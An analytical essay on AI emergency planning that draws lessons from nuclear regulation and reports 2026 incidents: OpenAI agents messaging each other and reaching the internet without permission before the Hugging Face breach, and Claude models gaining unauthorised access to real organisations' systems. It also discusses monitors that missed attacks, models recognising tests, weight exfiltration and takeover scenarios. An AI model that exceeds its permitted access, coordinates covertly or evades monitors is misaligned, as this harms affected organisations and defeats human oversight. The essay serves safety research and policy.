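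According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team at OpenAI noticed in May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. A month later, the on-call staff let the test continue after an alert. Even after agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize how significant the messages were. The information had not reached the people who needed to act on it. An exercise can expose this kind of fault if it begins with a junior employee noticing something odd rather than with a briefing for executives.

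Hugging Face also ran into an unexpected problem when its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own hardware, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It now advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it. A drill with realistic attack data would have revealed the problem before a real attack.

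### The four Claude intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day. By 24 July it had identified three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic told its testing partner about the cases and tried to contact the three organisations on Monday 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

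The first search had missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was going to investigate the other incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

| | OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | First three Claude intrusions | Fourth Claude intrusion |
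|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Hugging Face noticed the breach; OpenAI later linked it to its own agents | Anthropic, after a competitor's disclosure | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR |
| Time until the developer knew | 9 days | About three months for the earliest | About seven months |
| What the developer stopped | The tests, then all training and use of the main model involved | All cybersecurity evaluations | The run had ended months earlier |
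| Who heard | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Testing partner and affected organisations from 27 July, the public on 30 July | Affected organisations, then the public in September |

Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking for these incidents, but it had not been looking for them before. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A plan that started with an alert would have been useless in these cases because there was no alert.

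The three days between finding the incidents and notifying the victims included a weekend. The delay probably did little additional harm because the runs were over, but it would have mattered much more if an agent had still been using the victims' systems.

Anthropic's first explanation was also partly wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss good evidence that the systems were real. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. Anthropic was right to publish early, but anyone who receives a first notice about an AI incident should expect corrections.

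Governments had little part in responding to these incidents. California's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The government affected by the Medicare portal incident did not hear about it for about three months. The incidents therefore tested how well companies could investigate themselves and contact each other, but barely tested the offsite response that an emergency plan is meant to organise.

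### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke argues in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that some disaster plans are "fantasy documents", which organisations write for events that they have almost no experience of and could not control. The plans may not help much in a disaster, but they persuade regulators, the public and often the organisations themselves that somebody is in control. Many of the people who write these plans sincerely believe in them.

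Clarke distinguishes this from ordinary planning, in which people have enough experience to know what works. A fire department can check its plan for a house fire against thousands of earlier fires. Planners without such a record often compare the event to something more familiar. They might treat an evacuation from a nuclear accident as a larger version of rush-hour traffic, or an evacuation before a nuclear war as similar to one before a hurricane. These comparisons make the problem look manageable by leaving out whatever makes it different, such as fear of radiation.

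One of Clarke's cases is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989. The pipeline operator's plan covered a spill almost as large, and the operator promised to have equipment there within about five hours. The equipment took around 14 hours because the barge meant to carry it was out of service. The plan was also unrealistic about how much oil anyone could recover from the open sea, so even a faster response would not have fulfilled it.

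In February 1983, the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that no plan could protect residents in a serious accident at the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. The island is narrow, so many people east of the plant would have had to drive towards it to escape. The utility, the Long Island Lighting Company, wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic and do other jobs that normally belong to local government.

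The utility tested this plan in a federally graded exercise in February 1986. State and county officials refused to take part, so federal staff stood in for them. An NRC licensing board later found fundamental flaws in the plan, partly because the utility's workers had responded poorly to simulated accidents blocking the evacuation roads. After another exercise in 1988, FEMA reached a favourable conclusion, and the NRC issued a full-power licence in April 1989. By then the utility had agreed with the state to close the plant, which never operated commercially.

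In *Prosaic Organizational Failure* (1996), Clarke and Charles Perrow, another sociologist, describe the utility's plan as a fantasy document and attribute its failures to the ordinary behaviour of organisations, not to unusual incompetence. Replacing the staff would therefore not have fixed the problem. Shoreham is weaker evidence about nuclear emergency plans in general, since most counties cooperate and this county's refusal did much to make the plan unrealistic. But an AI developer would be in a similar position to the utility if its plan depended on hospitals, foreign governments and cloud companies that had never agreed to it.

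Clarke's argument also applies to modelling AI plans on nuclear ones. Comparing an escaped AI to a reactor accident makes it look more manageable because reactor accidents are familiar. But the comparison leaves out that an AI could copy itself, act at a distance and possibly work against the people responding. It is still useful for deciding who should call whom, but is little help in judging whether anyone could contain a capable AI after the call.

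### What imperfect plans are good for

Defenders of emergency planning reply that a plan doesn't have to predict the disaster to be useful. While preparing it, people learn what other organisations can do, meet the staff they will have to call, and practise skills that are useful in many emergencies. In 1987, emergency services in Sioux City, Iowa, rehearsed for the crash of a large airliner, although no airline flew such large aircraft there. Two years later, a badly damaged DC-10 made an emergency landing at the city's airport and broke apart. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. The rehearsal helped, but so did the pilots' skill, good weather and the lucky timing of hospital shift changes.

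This is a good reply for tasks that an AI emergency shares with other emergencies, such as waking the right people, switching a hospital to manual work, or persuading a data centre to disconnect a customer. It is weaker for tasks nobody has carried out, such as removing every copy of a highly capable model. Airliners had crashed before 1987, so responders knew roughly what to practise.

It also leaves one of Clarke's main concerns unanswered. If a regulator allows a dangerous activity because an emergency plan exists, a plan that merely improves people's skills may do harm overall by making the activity look safer than it is. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a mediocre plan reduces the expected damage from an AI emergency by 20%, but makes developers and regulators confident enough to accept twice the probability of one. The expected damage then rises by 60%. Whether a plan is useful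 and whether it justifies allowing the activity therefore need separate assessments. For example, a county could sensibly practise a poor evacuation plan for a nearby plant while opposing the plant's licence.

### Telling a working plan from a symbolic one

A plan that works only on paper can go unnoticed for years if nobody tests it. One way to test it is an unannounced drill. The joint NRC and FEMA guidance of 1980 asked for some nuclear exercises to be unannounced and some to start at night. An AI developer could stage the signs of a harmless, simulated escape on a Saturday night and tell only the few controllers running the drill. The on-call staff would then have to notice it, classify it, find someone with the authority to stop the model, and contact the owner of an affected system who had agreed to take part. Intruders spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company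 has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

Such drills can lead staff to mistake a real emergency for part of the exercise. On 11 September 2001, American air defence staff were in the middle of an exercise when they received the first report of a hijacking, and one of them asked whether it was real. Staff therefore need to treat every alarm as real until a controller confirms otherwise through a separate channel.

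Timing the response makes it harder for an organisation to claim a vague success. The clock should start when the first evidence appears, as it does for the nuclear deadline for declaring an emergency. OpenAI began stopping the tests within hours of the alert on 19 July, but the intrusion into Hugging Face had begun eight days earlier. In Anthropic's cases, there was no alert from which to time the response.

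One fast drill doesn't show that a team is reliable. A team that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of passing ten independent drills in a row. A team would have to pass 29 in a row before an observer could rule out a failure rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. That would take almost two and a half years of monthly drills, or 58 years of a nuclear plant's biennial exercises. Organisations therefore need many small drills as well as a few large ones, and they should expect to learn more from a failure than from a pass.

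Outside graders can report results that the organisation would prefer to ignore, if they are free to examine the response. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour, but the reviewers agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem, Mission Local reports. Their review, which was valuable for understanding the models, covered a period that ended on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's own response began. METR's later agreement with Anthropic is broader, covering transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and letting employees share confidential information. METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents across the industry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

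Exercise graders need protection from anyone who wants a good result, even when the graders work for a government. After the 1986 exercise at the Shoreham nuclear plant, Frank Petrone, FEMA's regional director, resigned rather than remove the report's statement that FEMA could not give reasonable assurance of public safety unless state and local governments participated.

A plan is also more credible if the organisation publishes its failures. FEMA's exercise reports are public, so residents can see which agencies performed badly. Anthropic similarly reported that, when it tested its new monitors on records of the Claude incidents, one type would have missed the most worrying case because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real. Attackers, and perhaps a hostile AI, could exploit such details, so a developer might reasonably repair a weakness before describing it.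 It could still publish its response times and the number of unresolved faults immediately.

By these standards, OpenAI's new response plan is promising but unproven. OpenAI is setting severity-based triggers for misaligned behaviour, such as attempts to get past boundaries or unauthorised coordination between agents, and will specify which teams must respond. These changes address faults from the summer. But the published outline doesn't mention drills, so nobody outside the company can yet tell how well the plan would work.

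Finally, somebody has to fix the problems a drill exposes. In July 2004, federal, state and local officials practised for a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans and left many residents stranded. They identified serious gaps in transport, shelter and medical care, but delayed some of the follow-up work for lack of money. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months after the exercise, before they had finished the plan.

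## What regulators require when no emergency response would be in time

Some accidents would happen too fast for even a well-rehearsed response. If the steel vessel around a reactor's core burst, the core would quickly lose its cooling, and fragments or a pressure wave could also break the containment. Officials might have no time to evacuate anyone. Nuclear regulators require "practical elimination" of such accidents, which means the designer must show that they are physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. The IAEA made this a requirement for new plants in 2012, and its 2024 guide, SSG-88, explains how to meet it.

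### Early and large releases

The requirement covers accidents that could cause an early release or a large release. The IAEA defines an early release as one for which offsite protective action is necessary but unlikely to be fully effective in time. A large release is one for which protective actions limited in time and area would not be enough to protect people and the environment.

Both definitions depend on what responders could do, and neither specifies an amount of radioactive material. A release that would reach a town three hours after the first warning is early if evacuating the town takes five hours, but not if it takes two. Some countries therefore define an early release separately for each site, based on local obstacles to protective action. Building a second road out of town could in principle mean that an accident no longer counts as an early release, even if the reactor is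 unchanged.

Whether a release counts as large depends on the scale of the response it would require. Moving a few thousand people for a week is a limited action, unlike abandoning a region for decades.

### How designers demonstrate it

Designers first list the accidents that could cause such releases. They identify physical events that could break or bypass the containment, such as a hydrogen explosion, and trace every sequence of failures that could lead to a severe accident to see whether it would threaten the containment. The list must cover every building that holds fuel and every operating mode, including refuelling, when the containment may be open. Designers can't leave out an accident just because it seems improbable.

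For each accident, they then choose equipment and procedures to prevent it, and document why they chose them over the alternatives. Prevention should depend on as few human actions as possible. If a human action is unavoidable, designers must assess whether staff would have the information, time and working conditions to carry it out.

The IAEA prefers proof that an accident is physically impossible. This proof must follow from the laws of nature, so it can't depend on a pump starting or an operator opening a valve. Few accidents can be ruled out this way, and the others must be shown, case by case, to be extremely unlikely.

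| Accident | What prevents it | Kind of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway chain reaction in a light-water reactor | The core's physics suppresses any increase in power | Physically impossible |
| Molten fuel sprayed out at high pressure, in a heavy-water reactor | The hot pressure tubes fail first, which releases the pressure | Physically impossible |
| Molten fuel sprayed out at high pressure, in a pressurised-water reactor | Staff open dedicated valves to lower the pressure | Extremely unlikely |
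| A burst reactor vessel | Suitable steel, careful manufacture, leak detection and inspection | Extremely unlikely |

Designers need an especially strong demonstration that the pressure vessel will not burst, because no later safety system could cope if it did. They must show that the steel has as few defects as possible and can tolerate those that remain. They must also know how defects grow, detect leaks continuously while the vessel is under pressure, and inspect it throughout its life. They can rely on technical standards that engineers have developed over decades.

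### What probability figures can do

Regulators use numerical goals. For new plants, the IAEA gives a typical goal of fewer than one case of core damage per 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The usual goal for large releases is about ten times stricter.

| Body | Target for large releases, per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, new designs | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
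| Canada's regulator | Below 1 in 1,000,000 for more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 |
| Finland's regulator | Below 1 in 2,000,000 for more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 |

With about 440 reactors in the world, a rate of one large release per million reactor-years would mean one every 2,300 years or so. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below that would take three million reactor-years without a large release, and the world has accumulated only about 20,000, so estimates of the rate come from models that combine the failure rates of many components. Chernobyl and Fukushima were both large releases, which puts the actual rate so far at about 100 times the target. Both plants were older designs, so this doesn't show that the calculations for new plants are wrong, but it is a good reason not to rely on calculations alone.

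The IAEA treats probabilities as supporting evidence. A designer who meets a numerical target must still do further engineering analysis and add reasonable protections. The target applies to the combined probability of all the accidents on the list, so ten accidents with a chance of one in five million each would together miss a target of one in a million.

### A standard without an agreed test

In *Defence in Depth and Practical Elimination of Early and Large Releases*, Modro, Bajs and Lyubarski complained that designers had little experience of demonstrating practical elimination and no specific guidance or criteria for doing so. According to a 2016 IAEA report, the latest designs could keep the frequency of early and large releases caused by faults inside the plant below one in a million per reactor-year. Modro and colleagues pointed out that even this might seem too high for something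 supposedly eliminated, and that nobody had agreed on a better figure.

SSG-88, published later, answers part of the complaint by setting out the steps and giving worked examples. But it does not specify how unlikely "extremely unlikely" is or how much radioactive material makes a release large, and it acknowledges that countries differ over the examples. Two competent regulators could still reach different conclusions about the same reactor.

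This is one reason the IAEA still requires offsite emergency plans after a designer has demonstrated practical elimination. Modro and colleagues likewise saw no reason to drop the plans while the proofs were so limited. A proof covers only the accidents that someone listed, and a response too late to protect everyone may still protect many people.

The nuclear requirements imply a general rule that the less an emergency response could achieve, the stronger the proof of prevention must be. Suppose an accident has a frequency *f* and would do damage *D* if nobody responded, and a response would prevent a fraction *e* of that damage. The expected damage is *fD*(1 − *e*). If the response would prevent 90% of the damage, the accident can be ten times as frequent as one with no effective response for the same expected damage. Underestimating *f* also matters more when *e* is close to zero, because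 a response would prevent little of the extra damage. However, regulators don't let operators use a good emergency plan to justify weak prevention.

### What would count as proof for AI

Many AI emergencies, such as an agent running on a few known servers, would not need practical elimination because responders could probably deal with them. The equivalent of an early release is an escape that outgrows the responders' capacity before they can act. In the earlier example of responders who clean 200 machines a day, this happens at about 1,440 copies. The equivalent of a large release is an escape that responders could stop only by shutting down networks or power across whole countries for a long time.

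Few AI safety measures would meet the nuclear standard for physical impossibility. Refusal training, monitors, access controls and kill switches are active protections that have to work when needed. Isolation is a better candidate, since a model on a computer with no network connection can't send its weights over the internet. But the isolation has to be physical. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how, in the four Claude intrusions, the models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Even with physical isolation, a person could carry the weights out, perhaps because the model persuaded them to.

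A slow connection could also physically limit how fast someone could steal a model's weights. Two terabytes of weights would take about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but about 185 days at one megabit per second. If the hardware could not exceed the slower speed, responders would have months to notice the theft. A thief could shorten this time by compressing the weights. Customers also need a reasonably fast connection to use a model, so this limit would work best for models in storage or testing.

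Everything else would need a demonstration that failure was extremely unlikely. The proof for a reactor vessel gives an idea of what that would involve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a useful comparison because it lists limitations of the company's own argument. The main concern is misalignment, meaning that a model has goals or tendencies its developer did not intend.

| Evidence for a reactor vessel | Closest equivalent for a model | Position in late 2026 |
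|---|---|---|
| The steel has as few defects as possible | Training reliably produces the intended behaviour | Developers still find serious faults after training, sometimes after release |
| The vessel tolerates remaining defects | A misaligned model still couldn't do catastrophic harm | Depends mostly on limits to the model's capabilities |
| Engineers know how defects grow | Developers can predict how behaviour changes in larger models | Anthropic warns that it might change suddenly |
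| Instruments detect leaks continuously | Monitors detect misbehaviour that the model tries to hide | Anthropic's monitor never caught 20 of 40 simulated attacks |
| Inspectors examine the vessel throughout its life | Developers have tests that a model can't distinguish from real use | Anthropic warns that models may recognise tests more often than it believes |
| Designers follow established standards | Developers follow agreed standards for proving alignment | No such standards exist |

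### Why there are no failure rates for AI

The IAEA expects a claim about reliability to rest on relevant failure data, tests, proven technology and operating experience. A manufacturer can test a thousand identical valves and count how many stick. Frontier models don't stay the same long enough to build up a comparable record. Developers often replace them within months, so much of users' experience is with a model that is no longer the latest.

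Large numbers of users only partly make up for this. A million conversations are a good test for a fault that appears in one conversation out of 10,000, but they may not reveal a fault that appears only when a model has a real opportunity to escape, because ordinary conversations may never provide one. Unlike a valve, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

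METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) based some of its confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 on weeks of public use without a major incident. This is extremely weak evidence about the rate of catastrophes. If catastrophes happened at a constant rate, four weeks without one would rule out only rates above about 39 a year, with 95% confidence. It is better evidence about capabilities, because some of the model's many users would probably have noticed a dramatic new ability.

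Nuclear designers have a similar problem with rare natural disasters, whose frequency they sometimes can't estimate with confidence. The IAEA advises them to add an adequate margin to the hazard the plant was designed for, without trying to estimate how often the larger hazard would occur. An AI developer could similarly protect each model as if it were considerably more capable than its tests suggested. Safety would then depend less on the tests being right, though this wouldn't prove that a catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

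### How the evidence of 2026 compares

Anthropic's risk report states its main claims in words rather than numbers. It calls unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in nearly all situations "very unlikely", and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose, for illustration, that these phrases mean 1% and 60%. If every model misaligned in this way would cause a catastrophe without mitigation, the chance of one would be 0.4% per model, which is 4,000 times one in a million. The comparison is rough because the units differ, but it shows that the argument clearly also depends on the model being unable to cause a catastrophe.

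The report also separates reversible threats from irreversible ones, as the nuclear rule would suggest. But for milder kinds of misalignment in models that Anthropic uses internally, it makes the same main claim for both, that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated". The nuclear rule would require a much stronger claim for irreversible threats.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public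 version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so it is better evidence about the quality of the company's argument than about the models.

Limited capability is a reasonable basis for thinking a model is safe. The argument holds whatever the model's goals are, so it is the closest thing AI has to a physical argument. Nuclear regulators accept a similar one when they let a new reactor run at up to 5 percent power before anyone has reviewed the offsite emergency plans. But the argument doesn't cover the next model, just as that permission doesn't cover full power. It can also fail for the current model if the model hides what it can do, a possibility that Anthropic lists among its limitations.

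The margin may already be thin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) had agreed with the low-risk conclusion of an earlier Anthropic report, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR has therefore repeatedly accepted the conclusion without accepting the proof. Its agreement is reassuring as a forecast, but a nuclear regulator would not license a plant without adequate proof that the risk was low.

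Some protections had also been missing without anyone noticing. According to a security blog's reading of the risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, and raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The IAEA expects operators to test such protections periodically, partly to find mistakes that have gone unnoticed since before the emergency.

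The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A nuclear plant's safety report must include or refer to every part of the safety demonstration. Operators also keep some details from the public, but the regulator sees them. An AI regulator with the same access could protect trade secrets without leaving the final judgement to the company.

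None of this refutes Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, but that is a much weaker claim than practical elimination. A low risk would not satisfy the nuclear rule if a failure would be too fast or too widespread for any response.

### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had postponed training its next model. The delay applies to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei says, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident prompted the decision.

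Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time these measures would gain. The estimates are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, favours a much longer slowdown.

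| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |

The pretraining delay gains so little time in this model because Anthropic's other research continues. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also considers the 14-day wait far too short. Even on the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins rapidly improving itself, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

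However, the nuclear rule requires proof, so what Anthropic could demonstrate in that time matters more. Six weeks of security work could make the weights noticeably harder to steal, which would be valuable because responders can do little about a well-hidden stolen copy. Six weeks of alignment work might improve the next model, but it is unlikely to produce the missing evidence about how misalignment develops or how to detect it reliably. To get that evidence, Anthropic would have to make the start of training depend on a result that outsiders could check, rather than on a date in January.

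The 14-day wait gives staff a chance to examine a model before it influences its successors. This would catch obvious faults and could stop some from spreading to later models. But the slowest of the three Claude Code faults took 34 days to reverse, and Anthropic discovered the January intrusion about seven months later, both long after a 14-day wait would have ended. The wait also leaves the company free to use the new model for other work, so it does little to prevent an escape during those two weeks.

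Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", though never zero. Lifland thinks getting them that low would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, because the American lead is too short for the United States to slow down alone for that long. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline would help only in emergencies where a warning leaves time to respond.

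Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Under nuclear licensing, by contrast, a plant stays off until the applicant has shown that it can run safely. One of Amodei's proposals would move AI in that direction by letting the government block a training run or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power but expects its use to involve contested judgements, given the state of risk assessment science. With evidence this uncertain, the outcome would often depend on whether the developer had to prove that the risk was acceptable or the government had to prove that it was unacceptable.

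## Whether recovery planning means anything for a superintelligence

An emergency plan is useful only if people can still act on it after prevention has failed. It is reasonable to assume they can if the failure involves an agent on a leased server or a worm built from a published model. This is much less certain with a superintelligence, which could outwit the responders. Some researchers think such a failure would be final before anyone could use the plan.

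### The argument that no plan would help

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known version of this argument in 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in online supplements such as *Will there be warning shots?* Applied to emergency planning, the argument has four premises:

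1. A superintelligence would foresee how people would respond and plan around it.
2. It would act openly only when it expected to win, and would hide its real goals until then.
3. Its first open move would disable the responders. In Yudkowsky's example, it persuades or pays someone to mix proteins ordered by email. The mixture builds microscopic machines, which spread around the world and kill everyone at once.
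4. Nobody would get a second attempt. Developers can learn from weaker systems, but they have to get the "first critical try" with a dangerous one right.

The last premise is an old point about existential risks, those that could permanently destroy humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2002 that trial and error can't work for such risks because there is no chance to learn from the error. Toby Ord, another philosopher, warned in *The Precipice* (2020) that our institutions developed in response to smaller disasters that people survived. Nuclear emergency planning developed this way, with the 1980 rule following Three Mile Island and the notification treaty following Chernobyl.

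If all four premises hold, recovery planning is worthless against a superintelligence and everything depends on prevention. But the premises describe a system that can already defeat everyone. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Most of the case for planning depends on the answers to those two questions.

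### How much a superintelligence could foresee

No system could predict everything. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, microscopic uncertainties grow until they affect large events, and that no amount of intelligence can eliminate all of these uncertainties. If the error in a prediction doubles every hour, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only about ten hours, and a million times more precisely by about twenty.

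An AI couldn't rely on a plan that required knowing exactly what a hundred officials would do next month, but it probably wouldn't need to. A chess program can't predict its human opponent's moves, yet it wins because it has a good answer to almost all of them. Responders could make the AI's task harder by keeping some measures secret or choosing at random which data centres to inspect, but not if the AI had a plan that worked against all their options.

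Physical limits are a better reason to doubt that everything would happen at once. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that an AI would have to run experiments to develop a new weapon or manufacturing technology, and that greater intelligence doesn't make an experiment finish sooner.

In Luuk's model, an agent picks the most useful available experiment with probability *β*, which represents its intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the candidates are useful, it picks a useful one with probability *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. With *r* at 10%, an agent with *β* = 0.9 picks a useful experiment 91% of the time and one with *β* = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the first makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. As useful experiments become rarer, the first agent's speed advantage rises toward a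 limit of 9 times.

Luuk then simulated agents whose physical tests took 100 times as long as digital ones. Even an agent that always chose the best experiment needed 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Needing outside authorisation also reduced the benefit of intelligence. In the digital setting, ten steps with long authorisation delays cut the smarter agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

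These results depend heavily on how the model defines intelligence. *β* can't exceed 1, and every agent spends the same time on each test. A real superintelligence might invent quicker tests, run thousands at once or learn more from published data. It might also steal the credentials it needed for authorisation. Luuk acknowledges that purely digital attacks are the main exception, and that an AI might need no new science if something catastrophic already existed behind a single weak barrier.

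Delay helps responders only if they know something is happening. If an AI spent 18 months running experiments through unsuspecting laboratories and someone noticed in the final week, the responders would have one week. This is a good reason to monitor places where an AI would have to do physical work. Gruetzemacher similarly suggests regulation to monitor equipment for bioengineering and for building things atom by atom.

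An AI that depended on human workers for electricity and chips would have a reason to keep them alive until it could replace them. This dependence could slow a takeover and leave people able to interfere. Yudkowsky expects that a sufficiently capable system could quickly stop depending on human infrastructure, but nobody has been able to test this.

### Why an AI might act too early

The second premise, that an AI would wait until it was nearly certain to win, assumes that waiting is safe. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives several reasons an early attempt might be clumsy or partial. A model might act early because it expects its developer to change its values before it is capable of a takeover. It might also be excellent at some tasks and poor at others, and overestimate its chances.

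Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking over now and would have a 95% chance in a year, but expects only a 10% chance that its developer will still be running it with the same goals by then. Waiting gives it a 9.5% chance of success, so a desperate attempt now is slightly better. An emergency plan would be very useful in the 90% of cases where the attempt failed, because responders would have to find copies of the AI, repair damage and work out what had happened.

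*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book implicitly assumes a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and weaker AI. If capabilities grow gradually, people will deal with many intermediate systems and can improve their response each time. But a comment on the essay says that an AI with a 95% chance of success would still be something new, even after a botched attempt by a weaker AI. Both points seem right. Gradual progress would give people more practice, but they would still have to get through the period when practice might no longer be enough.

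The incidents of 2026 support the view that weaker systems fail first. OpenAI's agents left enough evidence at Hugging Face for people to trace them, and the Claude models that broke into outside systems did not try to hide it. None of these incidents was an attempted takeover, so they provide little evidence about whether a much more capable model would be equally careless.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may cause disasters but doubt that people would learn the right lesson from them. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. They contrast AI with the Apollo programme, which recovered from a fatal fire in 1967 because engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause. AI developers can usually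 retrain a model until it misbehaves less, but they can't trace the fault to a particular part in the same way.

This seriously limits what a first emergency could teach. It matters less for response than for prevention, since responders can learn which contacts, logs and shutdown controls failed without understanding why the model did what it did. OpenAI's new severity triggers are an example. Better triggers would help with the next system of about the same ability but do much less to make a superintelligence safe.

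### Security that doesn't depend on being smarter

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, which RAND published in 2025, Vermeer and Heitzenrater dispute the idea that a superintelligence could get past every defence. They hypothesise that engineers could base safeguards on mathematical and physical limits that apply however intelligent the attacker is. The aim is to make an attack slower, more expensive and easier to detect, and they don't claim that a perfect defence is possible.

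In their main example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. Against increasingly capable versions of AIvan, the defenders move their keys offline, block radio signals, adopt encryption meant to resist quantum computers and finally use a one-time pad. Alice combines the message with a truly random key of the same length, which she and Bob never reuse. The intercepted text is then equally consistent with every possible message of that length, so no amount of computing could reveal the right one. Most other encryption relies on the unproven assumption that a certain problem is hard to solve, and a superintelligence might solve it.

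The pad protects only the message. AIvan could still steal the key before Alice used it, tamper with the device that generated it, or persuade Bob to reveal what he had read. Vermeer and Heitzenrater consider people a weak point, but one an attacker can't rely on, because persuasion can fail and someone may report the attempt. They recommend requiring several people to act together.

Suppose an AI had a 60% chance of persuading each of five key holders. If the chances were independent, it would persuade all five only about 8% of the time. But if it found a threat or an argument that worked on each of them 95% of the time, it would persuade all five about 77% of the time. There is very little evidence about which case is more realistic. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations and persuaded three of five volunteers to release it. This shows people can fail at this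 job, but a game between people is weak evidence about a superintelligence or about trained staff who have to act together.

Gruetzemacher uses this work to argue that resilience could turn some failures from "impossible" to recover from into "extremely costly". Experts would list the ways in which people could permanently lose control, then change the physical or institutional conditions that made each one possible. Two of the examples are:

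- Robots stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renews their cryptographic permission. The robots' hardware enforces this, so software can't override it.
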